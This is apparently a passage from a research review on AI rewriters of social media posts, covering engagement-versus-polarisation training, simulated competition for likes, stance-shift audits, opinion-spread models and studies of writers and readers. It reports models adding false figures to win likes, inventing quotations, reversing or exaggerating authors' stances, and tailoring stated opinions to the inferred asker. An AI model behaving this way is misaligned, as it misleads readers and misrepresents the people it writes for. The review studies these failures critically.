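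These two versions also supplied the preference pairs. For engagement, the preferred text was the more engaging version. For polarisation, it was the version GPT-4o mini had rated less polarising, and the researchers dropped articles with tied ratings. The less polarising version was usually the less engaging one, so the two sets of pairs mostly contained the same texts with opposite labels. The training data therefore contained few examples of text that was both engaging and low in polarisation.

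Training Llama 3 8B took three stages:

1. The model learned to imitate the more engaging versions, which gave the starting policy.
2. Ordinary DPO on the polarisation pairs produced a second model. Comparing its probabilities with those of the starting policy gives any text a reward for low polarisation.
3. Multi-objective DPO trained the final model on the engagement pairs, with an adjustment for polarisation.

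The loss in the last stage is:

loss = −log σ((*g* − *w*ₚ × *m*) / *w*ₑ)

Here *w*ₑ and *w*ₚ are the weights on engagement and low polarisation, and *m* is the preferred text's reward for low polarisation minus the rejected text's. Since the more engaging version is usually more polarising, *m* is usually negative.

The loss pushes *g* towards a weighted sum of the two differences in reward. Suppose the more engaging version scores 1.0 higher on engagement and 0.4 lower on the reward for low polarisation, and both weights are 0.5. The target for *g* is then 0.5 × 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3, compared with 1.0 if only engagement counted. If the version scored 1.2 lower on the polarisation reward, the target would be −0.1, and training would make that version slightly less likely.

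Cheng and colleagues compared the equal-weight version of this model with one trained by DPO for engagement alone. The table shows the average change from the original articles on the same 10-point scales. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each rated 983 articles, and students gave 180 sets of ratings on 70 of them.

| Judge | Engagement: engagement-only model | Engagement: two-goal model | Polarisation: engagement-only model | Polarisation: two-goal model |
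|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | +2.57 | +2.13 | +1.75 | +0.80 |
| Claude | +1.49 | +1.82 | +1.15 | +0.88 |
| Students | +0.62 | +0.62 | +0.23 | −0.20 |

The two-goal model reduced the trade-off between engagement and polarisation but did not remove it. By Gemini's ratings, it had 83% of the other model's gain in engagement and 46% of its rise in polarisation. By Claude's, it was more engaging than the other model but still had 77% of the rise in polarisation. The students' results look best, because polarisation fell below the original level. The paper reports that fall as highly significant, but the reported standard deviation implies a standard error of about 0.2, as large as the fall itself. The difference of 0.43 points between the two models is better supported. A single human rater who scored the whole test set found a similar difference of 0.46.

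Raising the weight on low polarisation from 0.1 to 0.9 further lowered the polarisation score by about 0.6 points, but it also lowered the engagement score by about 1.1. Changing the starting policy worked better. When the model first learned to imitate less polarising articles, and engagement was the added goal, polarisation fell 0.78 points below the originals and engagement stayed about the same.

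The two-goal model used less provocative language than the engagement-only one and gave a more balanced perspective. Adding balance is reasonable in a news report, but in a personal post it can produce a rewrite that endorses both sides, like that version of the school uniform post. A reward for low polarisation could therefore erase the author's opinion.

Neither goal measured whether the rewrites kept the facts. Cheng and colleagues checked the 983 rewritten articles by hand and found signs of invented or unfaithful content in only 3%, but their example suggests that the check was lenient. In the original article, the doctor for Congress tells senior Republican officials on a conference call that he can't test all 100 senators for the coronavirus. The two-goal model's version reports this but adds that his office "has not been in touch with Senate officials". The engagement-only version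 quotes him calling his testing protocols "robust and thorough", a quotation that does not appear in the original as printed.

### Competing for likes in a simulation

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when models compete for an audience. In their social media task, they gave a model a news article and prompted it to write a post that would get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts". The model wrote two posts per article, and 20 simulated users each chose one to like. GPT-4o mini played all the users, based on short biographies, some of which described film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

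The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B with two methods, rejection fine-tuning and text feedback. Rejection fine-tuning selects the post that most users preferred, much as best-of-N selection does, then trains the model to imitate that post and the reasoning the model wrote before it. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what each user thought of the two posts.

The headline result is that a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour. All three figures describe Qwen trained with text feedback:

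- **Engagement:** the trained model's posts beat the untrained model's in 57.5% of comparisons, which is 7.5 percentage points above an even split. It does not mean 7.5% more likes.
- **Disinformation:** the share of posts flagged rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 of the 1,024 test posts.
- **Harmful behaviour:** the share rose from 1.60% to 1.86%, or from about 16 posts to 19. Three runs of the same check on the untrained model's posts ranged from 1.37% to 1.95%, so this increase may be noise.

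"Disinformation" here also means only that GPT-4o found numbers or quantitative claims in a post that were not in the article. In one case, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. The check would miss a false accusation without numbers and flag a correct figure from another source.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated users described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The table shows the share of posts with added numbers for both audiences.

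| Model | Audience | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Biographies | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Qwen | Demographic profiles | 2.70% | 2.38% | 4.79% |
| Llama | Biographies | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Llama | Demographic profiles | 5.86% | 4.39% | 5.66% |

Training raised the win rate in all eight cases, but added numbers became more common in only three of them. The figures differ between audiences even before training, when no audience had influenced the models, which suggests that a change of one or two percentage points can be due to chance. Qwen's increase with text feedback is larger and appears with both audiences, so it is probably real. The experiment shows that competing for likes can make a model less accurate even when it is instructed to be accurate, but not that this usually happens.

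The simulation also does not show how real users would react. El and Zou tested their results on people only for sales pitches, where people chose the trained model's text in 56.2% of 925 choices. Simulated users saw two posts and had no way to check them, whereas real users can look up a claim or correct it in a reply. El and Zou acknowledge that such checks and corrections might reduce the problem. Their models also wrote new posts from news articles, so the experiment did not measure how often a rewriter would distort someone else's words.

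### The school uniform post again

Engagement could also change which rewrite of the school uniform post scores highest. A fourth version, "Sharpened", drops the insult but is written to attract attention: "Schools are robbing poor families with uniforms, and they can't show that a single child learns more." It makes an accusation against schools that the author never made. All the scores below are invented.

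| Rewrite | Civility | Similarity | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult removed | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Certainty weakened | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Both sides endorsed | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Sharpened | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The reward is the weighted sum of the three scores:

| Weights (civility, similarity, engagement) | Insult removed | Certainty weakened | Both sides endorsed | Sharpened |
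|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | **0.82** | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.78 | **0.79** | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.74 | 0.80 | **0.85** | 0.58 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | **0.72** | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 | **0.72** |

Without engagement, a high weight on civility favours the version that gives up the author's stance. A small weight on engagement corrects this, because a firm opinion attracts more reactions than a vague one. A larger weight favours the false accusation. The faithful version wins at a weight of 0.2, but the engagement score doesn't measure faithfulness, so a different post or audience could easily produce another winner. Giving similarity a weight of 0.6 also selects the faithful version, without rewarding engagement. A platform that wants engagement could reject any rewrite that changes a claim, then choose the most engaging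 of the rest.

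## Audits of stance shifts and a model of how they spread

A rewriter that sometimes misstates an author's position does more harm to public debate if it consistently shifts posts towards one side of an issue (a directional bias) than if its mistakes fall equally on both sides. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) used thousands of human-written texts to test nine language models for such biases, and found them on most of the topics they tested. They then used a mathematical model to show how a small shift in each post could add up to a larger shift in what people think. The larger shift depends on how easily people influence each other and how many of them use the tool, both of which the researchers assumed rather than measured.

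### How the audit scored stance

The nine models came from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families, and all were open except OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. In the first task, they were asked to turn a sentence from a website into a post, on eight topics including gun control, the death penalty and school uniforms. In the second, they were asked to improve an existing tweet about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump. This task imitates a button that LinkedIn offered for more than two years. Abortion appears in both tasks, so there were 13 topics in all.

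Each model received three separate requests per tweet, to improve it, to make it more engaging, and to write a more polished version. Every request included the same instruction to make posts clear and concise "while keeping the user's voice and meaning". Each model answered each request five times, producing 15 rewrites per tweet.

To score stance, Tsirtsis and colleagues built five classifiers for each topic, each with a different embedding model. A classifier averages the embeddings of human texts that support the topic, does the same for texts that oppose it, and checks which average a new text is closer to. The researchers combined the five results into one score from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), giving more weight to the more accurate classifiers. On human-written tweets, the score was on the correct side 87% of the time, ranging from 82% on feminism to 92% on climate change.

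The score measures how confident the classifiers are about which side an author is on, not how strongly the author feels. For example, one tweet asks Hillary Clinton's campaign to stop sending emails and ends with the hashtag "stillvotingforyou". The rewrite says the author "can't wait to vote for you", and the score rises from 0.72 to 0.98. Some of that rise reflects added enthusiasm, but some may only reflect text that is easier to classify. Clearer writing alone can't produce a directional bias, because it should push opponents' posts towards 0 as much as it pushes supporters' posts towards 1.

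The shift caused by an edit is the rewrite's score minus the original's. For each language model and topic, Tsirtsis and colleagues estimated the average shift with a mixed-effects regression, which allows for repeated measurements, because 15 rewrites of the same tweet are not independent. The regression gives each tweet and each of the three requests its own adjustment, and accounts for which side the original was on. They sampled equal numbers of supporting and opposing tweets, up to 200 of each.

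They left out any rewrite that the classifiers placed on the opposite side from the original, because an author would probably refuse to post it. The main results therefore cover only rewrites that shifted a post's stance but kept it on the author's side.

### Which way the posts moved

Gemma 3 12B, the model the paper examines most closely, produced a statistically significant shift on all six tweet topics, moving posts in favour of every topic except atheism. The other models showed similar patterns, though a few combinations of model and topic had no significant shift. In the drafting task, the models favoured gun control and marijuana legalisation and pushed against the death penalty, according to the same researchers' summary, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026).

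Most of these directions look politically liberal, but Gemma also moved posts in favour of Donald Trump. A preference for upbeat language could explain part of the pattern, since a cheerful post about a person or cause usually supports that person or cause. It might also explain the exception for atheism. All six tweets the paper prints on that topic are about God or Christianity, and a warmer tweet about Christianity counts as opposition to atheism. One says that Jesus "wasn't real", and Gemma rewrote it to say that his story "continues to inspire and challenge us today". Cheerfulness explains the shift against the death penalty less well, so a political lean probably contributes too.

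The worst failures are among the rewrites left out of the main results. The table shows the percentage of texts whose stance reversed for two of the models. The last three topics come from the drafting task.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: for → against | Gemma 3 12B: against → for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4 | 60.8 | 0.9 | 18.8 |
| Climate change | 6.4 | 56.7 | 0.6 | 14.9 |
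| Abortion (tweets) | 1.7 | 16.6 | 0.9 | 5.6 |
| Donald Trump | 7.9 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Atheism | 19.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Gun control | 0.2 | 31.6 | 0.6 | 20.8 |
| Death penalty | 21.8 | 0.3 | 11.2 | 1.6 |
| School uniforms | 4.5 | 7.3 | 3.6 | 4.3 |

By this measure, Gemma reversed the stance of most tweets that opposed feminism and almost none that supported it. GPT-5.6 Luna reversed far fewer tweets overall, but it still turned about a fifth of the tweets arguing against gun control into tweets supporting it. Both models reversed relatively few tweets about school uniforms.

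Some reversals are clear. In one tweet, the hashtag "AbortionIsMurder" became "ProChoice". Another tweet mocked alarm about melting ice and called climate change a hoax, but Ministral took the sarcasm literally and added the hashtag "ClimateAction". Other reversals may be classifier errors. If people who oppose feminism on Twitter are often rude about it, a classifier that learned from their tweets may treat politeness as a sign of support. It would then label a polite rewrite as supportive even if the rewrite kept the author's view.

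As a check, Tsirtsis and colleagues told Gemma to hold views ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal before it edited the tweets. As the instructions became more liberal, the shift in favour of Clinton grew and the shift in favour of Trump shrank. As they became more conservative, the shift in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed. The scores therefore depend on political content, although they may also depend on politeness. The researchers suggest repeating the analysis with human judges, which would help separate the two.

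### Whether a model's opinions predict its edits

An obvious explanation for directional bias is that a model edits posts towards its own view. To test this, the researchers had each model complete the statement "Regarding [topic], I believe that" and scored the result with the same classifiers. These scores had a moderate correlation of 0.41 with the average shifts in the tweets, so stated opinions account for about 17% of the variation in shifts (0.41²).

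Atheism is again the clearest exception, because the models' direct answers about it were favourable but their edits shifted tweets against it. A developer who checked only the direct answers would therefore wrongly expect the edits to favour atheism.

A model's stated opinion can also change with who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three political questionnaires to six leading models and varied the asker's apparent identity. All six leaned left by default. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share of answers closer to Democrats' views fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, and all six models moved to the right of centre. The correlation of 0.41 might therefore have been different if the models had been asked for their opinions in another way. Testing a model's edits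 directly avoids this problem.

### From improving posts to softening them

The models in this audit were asked to improve a post, polish it or make it more engaging, but not to make it less hostile. Asking for a more engaging post in particular invites stronger language, so the shifts may differ in direction and size for a model that is asked to soften posts.

Other experiments suggest that the task does affect the direction of the shift. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) had nine models write arguments for a given position on 112 debate propositions. A second copy of the same model then read each argument and chose the position it expressed, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". No model recovered the original position more than 70% of the time with the standard prompts. GPT-5.4 recovered "agree strongly" in 99.6% of cases but plain "agree" in only 14.7%. Most errors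 made a moderate position extreme, moved a neutral one to one side, or reversed the position. Some errors come from the reading step, so these figures overstate how much the writing step shifted positions.

In a study by Abdulhai and colleagues, by contrast, writers who relied heavily on a model were more likely to stay neutral. The study asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini. Extensive use of the model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. The participants decided for themselves how much to use it, so people with weaker opinions may have relied on it more. But the result resembles the behaviour of the rewriter that Ziegenbein and colleagues trained for appropriateness, which often replaced a stance with respect for all views.

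Telling a model to keep the author's meaning does not reliably work, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to softening posts. The instruction failed for all nine models tested here, and softening a post gives more reason to change its content than polishing it does. Asking a model to check its own work may help somewhat. The share of positions GPT-5.4 preserved rose from 59% to 78% when Liu and colleagues let it reason for longer and told it to compare each argument with the intended position and revise it if necessary.

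The scoring method carries over less well to a softener, which changes politeness on purpose. If the classifiers do confuse politeness with support, they would make more mistakes on a softener's rewrites. An audit would need stance judgements from people, or a classifier trained on polite and rude texts from both sides.

### How a small shift can grow

To study what happens when many people use the same editing tool, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a model of social influence that Friedkin and Johnsen published in 1990. Each person has an opinion between 0 and 1. In every round, people form a new opinion by mixing the one they started with and the opinions they see their neighbours express. A neighbour is anyone whose posts they read. The new element is that the AI edits those posts first, so that people react to the edited versions:

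new opinion = λ × initial opinion + (1 − λ) × average of neighbours' edited opinions

The weight λ represents stubbornness, from 0 for people who keep nothing of their initial view to 1 for people who ignore everyone else. Some neighbours can count more than others in the average.

The simplest case to work out is one in which everybody starts at 0.5 and λ is 0.2. Suppose the AI turns a post that expresses opinion *x* into one that expresses 0.9*x* + 0.08. A single edit then moves a post from 0.50 to 0.53. Because everyone starts with the same opinion and sees the same shift, they all stay in step, and one equation describes the whole population:

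new *x* = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9*x* + 0.08) = 0.164 + 0.72*x*

Starting from 0.5, this gives 0.524 after one round, 0.541 after two, 0.569 after five and 0.583 after ten. The opinion stops changing when the new *x* equals the old one:

*x* = 0.164 + 0.72*x*, so 0.28*x* = 0.164 and *x* ≈ 0.586

This resting point is called the equilibrium. Without the AI, everyone would have stayed at 0.5. A single edit shifts a post by 0.03, but people's opinions end up at 0.586, almost three times as far from where they started. Their posts shift further, to 0.607, because the AI still edits each one.

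The shift grows because people pass it on. In the first round, readers put a weight of 0.8 on posts that the AI has moved by 0.03, so their opinions move by 0.024. Their next posts start from the new opinion, and the AI shifts those posts again. Each later round moves opinions 72% as far as the round before, so the total is 0.024 × (1 + 0.72 + 0.72² + …) = 0.024 / 0.28, which is again 0.086.

Here, the AI edits each post only once, and people carry the change from one post to another. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) instead tested chains of repeated rewriting in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*.

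Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an invisible neighbour whose opinion never changes. In the example, that opinion is 0.8, the only value the AI leaves unchanged (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.08 = 0.8). Each person's new opinion is then 20% their initial view, 72% their neighbours' actual opinions and 8% the AI's. The neighbours' opinions keep changing, but the initial view stays at 0.5 and the AI's opinion at 0.8. In the long run, the population settles at the average of these two fixed opinions, weighted 20 to 8, which is 0.586. The AI's small weight has a lasting effect because it applies at every update and others' opinions don't affect the AI's.

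For any edit of the form *mx* + *b*, the paper proves that opinions settle at a single equilibrium. It also gives a formula for how much the network multiplies the average shift from a single edit:

amplification = (1 − λ) / (1 − *m*(1 − λ))

The formula assumes that everyone is equally stubborn and that each person has as much influence on others, in total, as others have on them. With *m* = 0.9 and λ = 0.2, it gives 0.8 / 0.28, or about 2.9. The result depends heavily on λ, as the same example shows with other values:

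| Weight on initial opinion (λ) | Final opinion | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.642 | 4.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.586 | 2.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.557 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.527 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.507 | 0.2 |

When people put a weight of more than about 0.47 on their initial opinions, the network dampens the AI's effect instead of amplifying it. The population's opinion still shifts, but by less than the stance of a single edited post.

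The same formula applies to a softener that favours neither side. Suppose it pulls every post slightly towards 0.5, turning *x* into 0.9*x* + 0.05. If everyone starts at 0.3, a single edit gives 0.32, and the population settles at about 0.357. Moving everyone towards the middle is a directional bias whenever most people are on one side, so a rewriter that adds support for both sides of every question could weaken a majority opinion even without a political lean.

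### Simulations on real networks

Real networks are more complicated than the example, and real edits are not linear, so Tsirtsis and colleagues ran the model on part of the Twitter network, with 81,306 users and about 1.8 million follower links. They used the audit results to estimate how Gemma 3 12B changes posts at each point on the opinion scale. Some users were adopters, whose posts always went through the AI, and the rest posted their own words.

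In the main setting, λ averaged 0.3 and 40% of users leaned in favour of the topic. Supporters started at around 0.75 and opponents at around 0.25. Each simulation ran for 100 rounds, and the researchers repeated it with 20 random starting points.

On abortion, the average opinion began opposed and stayed opposed when nobody used the AI. The more adopters there were, the further it moved towards support. With 60% adopters, the final average opinion had shifted more on topics where the edits were more biased. Results were similar on networks from Facebook and Google Plus.

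They also varied the stubbornness of users and the share initially in favour, again with 60% adopters. On abortion, the final shift was up to 8.9 times as large as the average shift from a single round of edits. This is the maximum across all the settings they tried, so it doesn't describe a typical platform. In the simple model, the amplification is below (1 − λ) / λ, so a factor of 8.9 would require people to put a weight λ of no more than about 0.1 on their initial opinions. The shift itself was largest when the two sides were almost equal in size and the AI favoured the smaller one.

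The researchers also tested a version in which stubbornness and use of the AI change over time. In this version, people become less stubborn when others disagree with them more, and use the AI less when their own views are strong. The paper reports that opinion moved further towards the AI's side when strong views reduced use of the AI more, and less far when disagreement weakened stubbornness more. Both effects are the opposite of what the basic model suggests, and the paper does not explain them. The sentence reporting these results may have swapped the two settings.

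### What the large shift depends on

The amplification occurs only if people move towards whatever they read. The model leaves out readers who distrust polished posts or react against them, and experiments on how readers perceive AI-edited opinions can test this assumption. Experiments with people support the original model of social influence, but they cover how people influence each other, not how they respond to text that an AI has changed.

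People must also keep posting through a tool with the same bias. If different groups used tools with opposite biases, some of the shifts would cancel out. Opposite biases seem unlikely with current models, since the audit found similar biases across companies. The simulations also leave out news and events outside the platform, which could easily matter more than the edits.

The simulated adopters never refuse an edit, but real authors might correct a post that overstates their view, and each correction would interrupt the process. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the worrying shifts are moderate, such as "agree" becoming "agree strongly", and authors may be more willing to accept these than a reversal.

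The assumption about adoption is probably the weakest. In the worked example, the final opinion would be 0.558 instead of 0.586 if only 60% of each person's neighbours used the AI, and 0.504 if 3% did. A tool that rewrites only very hostile posts might be closer to the 3% case, since only about 3% of the political tweets that Habibi and colleagues studied were highly toxic. But it might change each post more, and its effect would be uneven if one side's posts triggered it more often.

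LinkedIn's experience shows how hard it is to choose a realistic figure. In 2025 its chief executive, Ryan Roslansky, said that few members used the writing tool because they did not want to sound like an AI (Shibu, 2025, *LinkedIn’s AI Writing Tool Isn’t as ‘Popular’ as the CEO Thought*). In July 2026 the company removed it and a similar tool for messages because of low-quality AI content. The company's product chief said the replacement "proofreads your words, but does not change your voice" (Engadget, *LinkedIn is testing a 'seems like AI slop' reporting tool*). Neither the company's announcement nor the press reports mention shifts in stance.

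*LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a study by the detection company Pangram that classified 40% of LinkedIn's long posts and 30% of its short ones as fully AI-generated. Many people evidently write with outside tools, so removing LinkedIn's own AI writing button does not remove the bias, though it means no single company controls it.

A field experiment could replace several of these assumptions with measurements. A platform could offer the tool to some communities and not others, then survey members' opinions over several months. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study like this on a real platform. Until one is done, the model gives stronger evidence that amplification is possible than that it is happening.

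### An audit of explanations on X

Platforms also choose the instructions their AI tools follow, and these can create a bias of their own. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested this with "Explain this post", a feature on X in which the company's model, Grok, gives background information about a post. The feature adds Grok's explanation without rewriting the post.

The researchers took 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life tweets that were still online, with no more than one from any account. X has published the feature's prompt, so the researchers could send it to Grok 4.1 Fast themselves. Grok answered five times for each tweet and gave three short claims each time, for a total of 1,170. GPT-5.4 then classified each claim as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral.

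For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the author's side and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half of the claims supported the author's side and 4% opposed it. After allowing for repeated answers about the same post, Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life author than a pro-choice one (95% interval 9 to 38). It was also about 4 points more likely to contradict a pro-choice author.

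To find the cause, the researchers removed the prompt's four guidelines one at a time. Only one guideline significantly increased both differences. It asks for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", and tells Grok to remain objective. It added about 20 points to the gap in support, and without it neither difference was statistically significant. Wachter and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the words about mainstream narratives, but the researchers removed the whole guideline at once, so the experiment can't show which words were responsible. The word "based", internet slang for being unafraid to say unpopular things, might also have contributed.

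This audit is narrower than the one on edited posts. It covers one topic, the tweets date from 2016, and a single language model judged every claim. Many of the claims are statements of fact, and the judge counted a fact as taking a side if it supported that side. Grok might explain posts differently now, since X can change the prompt or the model at any time.

The opinion model fits this explanation feature less well than rewriting, because it assumes that people react only to what the AI produces. Someone who asks for an explanation has already seen the original post and can compare the two.

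The models in the editing audit favoured abortion, while Grok's explanations favoured its opponents. One guideline accounted for most of the difference in how Grok's explanations treated the two sides' posts. Gemma's edits also changed direction when the researchers added a sentence about its political views. Testing a model by itself is therefore not enough to show that a platform's rewriter is fair. An auditor needs the exact prompt the platform uses, and has to repeat the test whenever the prompt or the model changes. The audit of Grok was possible because X publishes its prompt. The researchers argue that EU law probably does not require platforms to prevent such biases.

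## Experiments with writers and readers

Authors can refuse a rewrite they see before posting, but this protects their meaning only if they notice what has changed and care enough to object. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write political opinions with and without AI, and 11,091 others judge the writers from the text alone. Writers usually approved the AI's text, but it made them seem more extreme and more confident than their own words did. An author's approval is therefore weak protection, at least when a tool drafts or polishes an opinion. None of the large experiments described here used a tool trained to soften hostile posts.

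### How the main study worked

The main study took place in the summer of 2025, with 1,501 writers who matched the UK census on age, gender and race. Each writer received three political propositions, drawn at random from a list of 100. For each proposition, the procedure was:

1. The writer rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.
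2. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o wrote another paragraph. The model received only the rating, only the list of reasons, or the writer's full paragraph with a request to "rewrite" or "improve" it.
3. The writer edited the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion.
4. The writer chose which paragraph they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone, or said that they liked both equally.
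5. About ten readers rated each paragraph and its writer on 29 attributes. Nobody told them that AI might be involved.

The researchers then compared readers' ratings of the AI paragraphs, including any edits, with their ratings of the same writers' own paragraphs. The main results leave out the 15.7% of cases in which the writer preferred their own version, since those writers would probably not have posted the AI version.

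### Calmer but more extreme

All 29 attributes changed significantly. The table shows some of those that readers rated on a 100-point scale.

| Impression of the writer or text | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| Extreme in political opinion | +4.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Open to changing their view | −0.8 |
| Angry | −3.7 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Informative | +23.4 |

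The models reduced anger without being asked to, yet the opinions seemed more extreme, so a calmer tone doesn't show that a claim has become more moderate. For example, someone might write, "I'm sick of school uniforms. They cost poor families money, and I doubt they help anyone learn." An AI version might remove both the irritation and the doubt: "School uniforms place an unjustifiable burden on poor families and offer no educational benefit."

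These changes are modest for any one writer. The rise in confidence is about a third of a standard deviation of the ratings for human paragraphs. But all three models shifted nearly every attribute in the same direction and by similar amounts.

The figures in the table also combine rewriting with drafting. In about two thirds of cases, the model never saw the writer's paragraph and had to invent much of the text. Across the 20 attributes with a 100-point scale, the average change was 10.5 points when the model received only a rating and 10.2 when it received only the reasons. It fell to 6.0 when the model was asked to improve the full paragraph and 4.8 when it was asked to rewrite it. These lower figures are a better guide to a softener, which also works from the full text. But they also average in attributes such as clarity and informativeness, so they don't show how much of the added extremity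 remained.

Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers with what the writers had reported about themselves, and found that AI made the impressions less accurate overall. Some people hold firm opinions but write vaguely, and a model could help them say what they mean. Many writers believed this had happened. In 52% of the cases where they preferred the AI paragraph, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

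### Why writers approve

Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of those edits were small. They preferred the AI paragraph in 63% of cases and liked both equally in about 21%. Yet when Röttger and colleagues asked them to rate how acceptable various changes would be from 0 to 100, writers gave an average of 35 to AI making their political views seem more extreme and 81 to AI making their writing clearer. Many of them therefore accepted a change that they disliked in principle.

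Part of the reason may be that the changes were offered together. A writer who wanted the clearer paragraph had to accept the stronger claims too or remove them by hand. Suggesting each edit separately would make it easier to reject only the stronger claims.

Good prose may also discourage people from checking it. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found in an experiment that participants made fewer edits to AI-generated scientific abstracts than to human-written ones, mainly because of qualities of the text such as readability. Participants with doctorates did the opposite. Experience with a type of writing may therefore help people notice problems, but few social media users have comparable training in checking their own posts.

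People also seem to apply a low standard when they check AI-written text. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an AI that suggested one-sided text as they typed. The researchers replayed each session and asked what the writer had been thinking. Many had accepted a suggestion if they broadly agreed with it, or if it didn't contradict them. Writers felt in control because they could refuse suggestions, even when they accepted them. One noticed having "deviated from my original neutral stance" but was content because they could always change the text back.

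A softened post could easily pass such a check. An author who believes that "nobody has shown" that uniforms help pupils learn would probably also agree that "it is not clear" that they do. To notice the loss, the author has to judge whether the new sentence keeps the full meaning of the old one, which is harder than judging whether it is true.

Writers' satisfaction is also a poor guide to how a model has affected their writing. In the essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, people who relied heavily on a model said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote without AI.

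Heavy use of AI made essays more neutral in one study and opinions more extreme in the other. A likely explanation is that Röttger's models always received an opinion to express, while participants in the essay experiment could ask the model to write before they had taken a side. A hostile post usually gives the model a clear opinion, which could make the rewrite more extreme, but an instruction to soften the post should make it more neutral.

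Röttger and colleagues point out that people with something at stake might check and edit more than these participants did. The participants were recruited online to answer assigned questions, and nothing happened to them if the paragraph misrepresented their views.

### Warnings, instructions and selection

The researchers tried three ways to reduce the problem, the simplest of which was a warning. They recruited 669 new writers and showed most of them a notice before they edited the AI paragraph and again before they chose between the two versions. Depending on the group, the notice said that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme and less open to change, that it tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, or both. None of the notices had a significant effect on how often people edited the AI text or preferred it to their own.

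Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance probably doesn't explain why writers approve AI text, which goes further than the experiment supports. Writers can know that AI tends to exaggerate and still not notice which sentence is exaggerated. A notice that quoted "offer no educational benefit" next to the writer's original "I doubt they help" would be a stronger test.

The other two remedies changed what the model produced. In this experiment, 769 writers gave the models only their reasons, because the models had exaggerated most with this kind of input.

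| Method | Added extremity | Writers who preferred the AI paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| No change | +7.4 | 58.9% |
| Instruction to preserve stance | +6.2 | – |
| Selection by reward models | +3.4 | 48.8% |

The 113-word instruction told the model that AI makes opinions seem more extreme, that most writers dislike this, and that it should not distort the writer's position. The small improvement could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08).

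Selection worked better. It is a form of best-of-N selection, which Nextdoor used to choose subject lines, but here the aim was to match the author's position. The researchers trained one reward model to predict what stance readers would see in an AI paragraph. They trained another to predict, from the writer's list of reasons, what stance readers would see in the writer's own paragraph. The program generated ten candidates and kept the one with the smallest penalty:

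penalty = weight × |*d*|, where *d* = |candidate's stance − 50| − |writer's stance − 50|

Both stances run from 0 to 100, and 50 is the midpoint, so *d* is positive if the candidate is more extreme than the writer. The weight is then 0.688, and otherwise it is 0.448. These numbers reflect the shares of writers who had objected to AI making them seem more extreme or more moderate. Suppose the proposition is that schools should require uniforms, and the predicted stance of an opponent's own paragraph is 20:

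| Candidate's predicted stance | *d* | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (much more opposed) | +12 | 8.3 |
| 15 (slightly more opposed) | +5 | 3.4 |
| 26 (slightly less opposed) | −6 | 2.7 |
| 80 (in favour) | 0 | 0 |

Among the candidates that oppose uniforms, the program picks the one at 26, although the one at 15 is closer to the writer, because the weights penalise exaggeration more than moderation. The last row shows a flaw in the formula: it compares only distances from the midpoint, so a paragraph that reverses the writer's position gets a perfect score. This probably mattered little in the experiment, since a model given an opponent's reasons will rarely argue in favour. It would matter more for softening, because some of the rewriters described earlier did reverse the writer's position. Comparing the two stances directly would fix the flaw.

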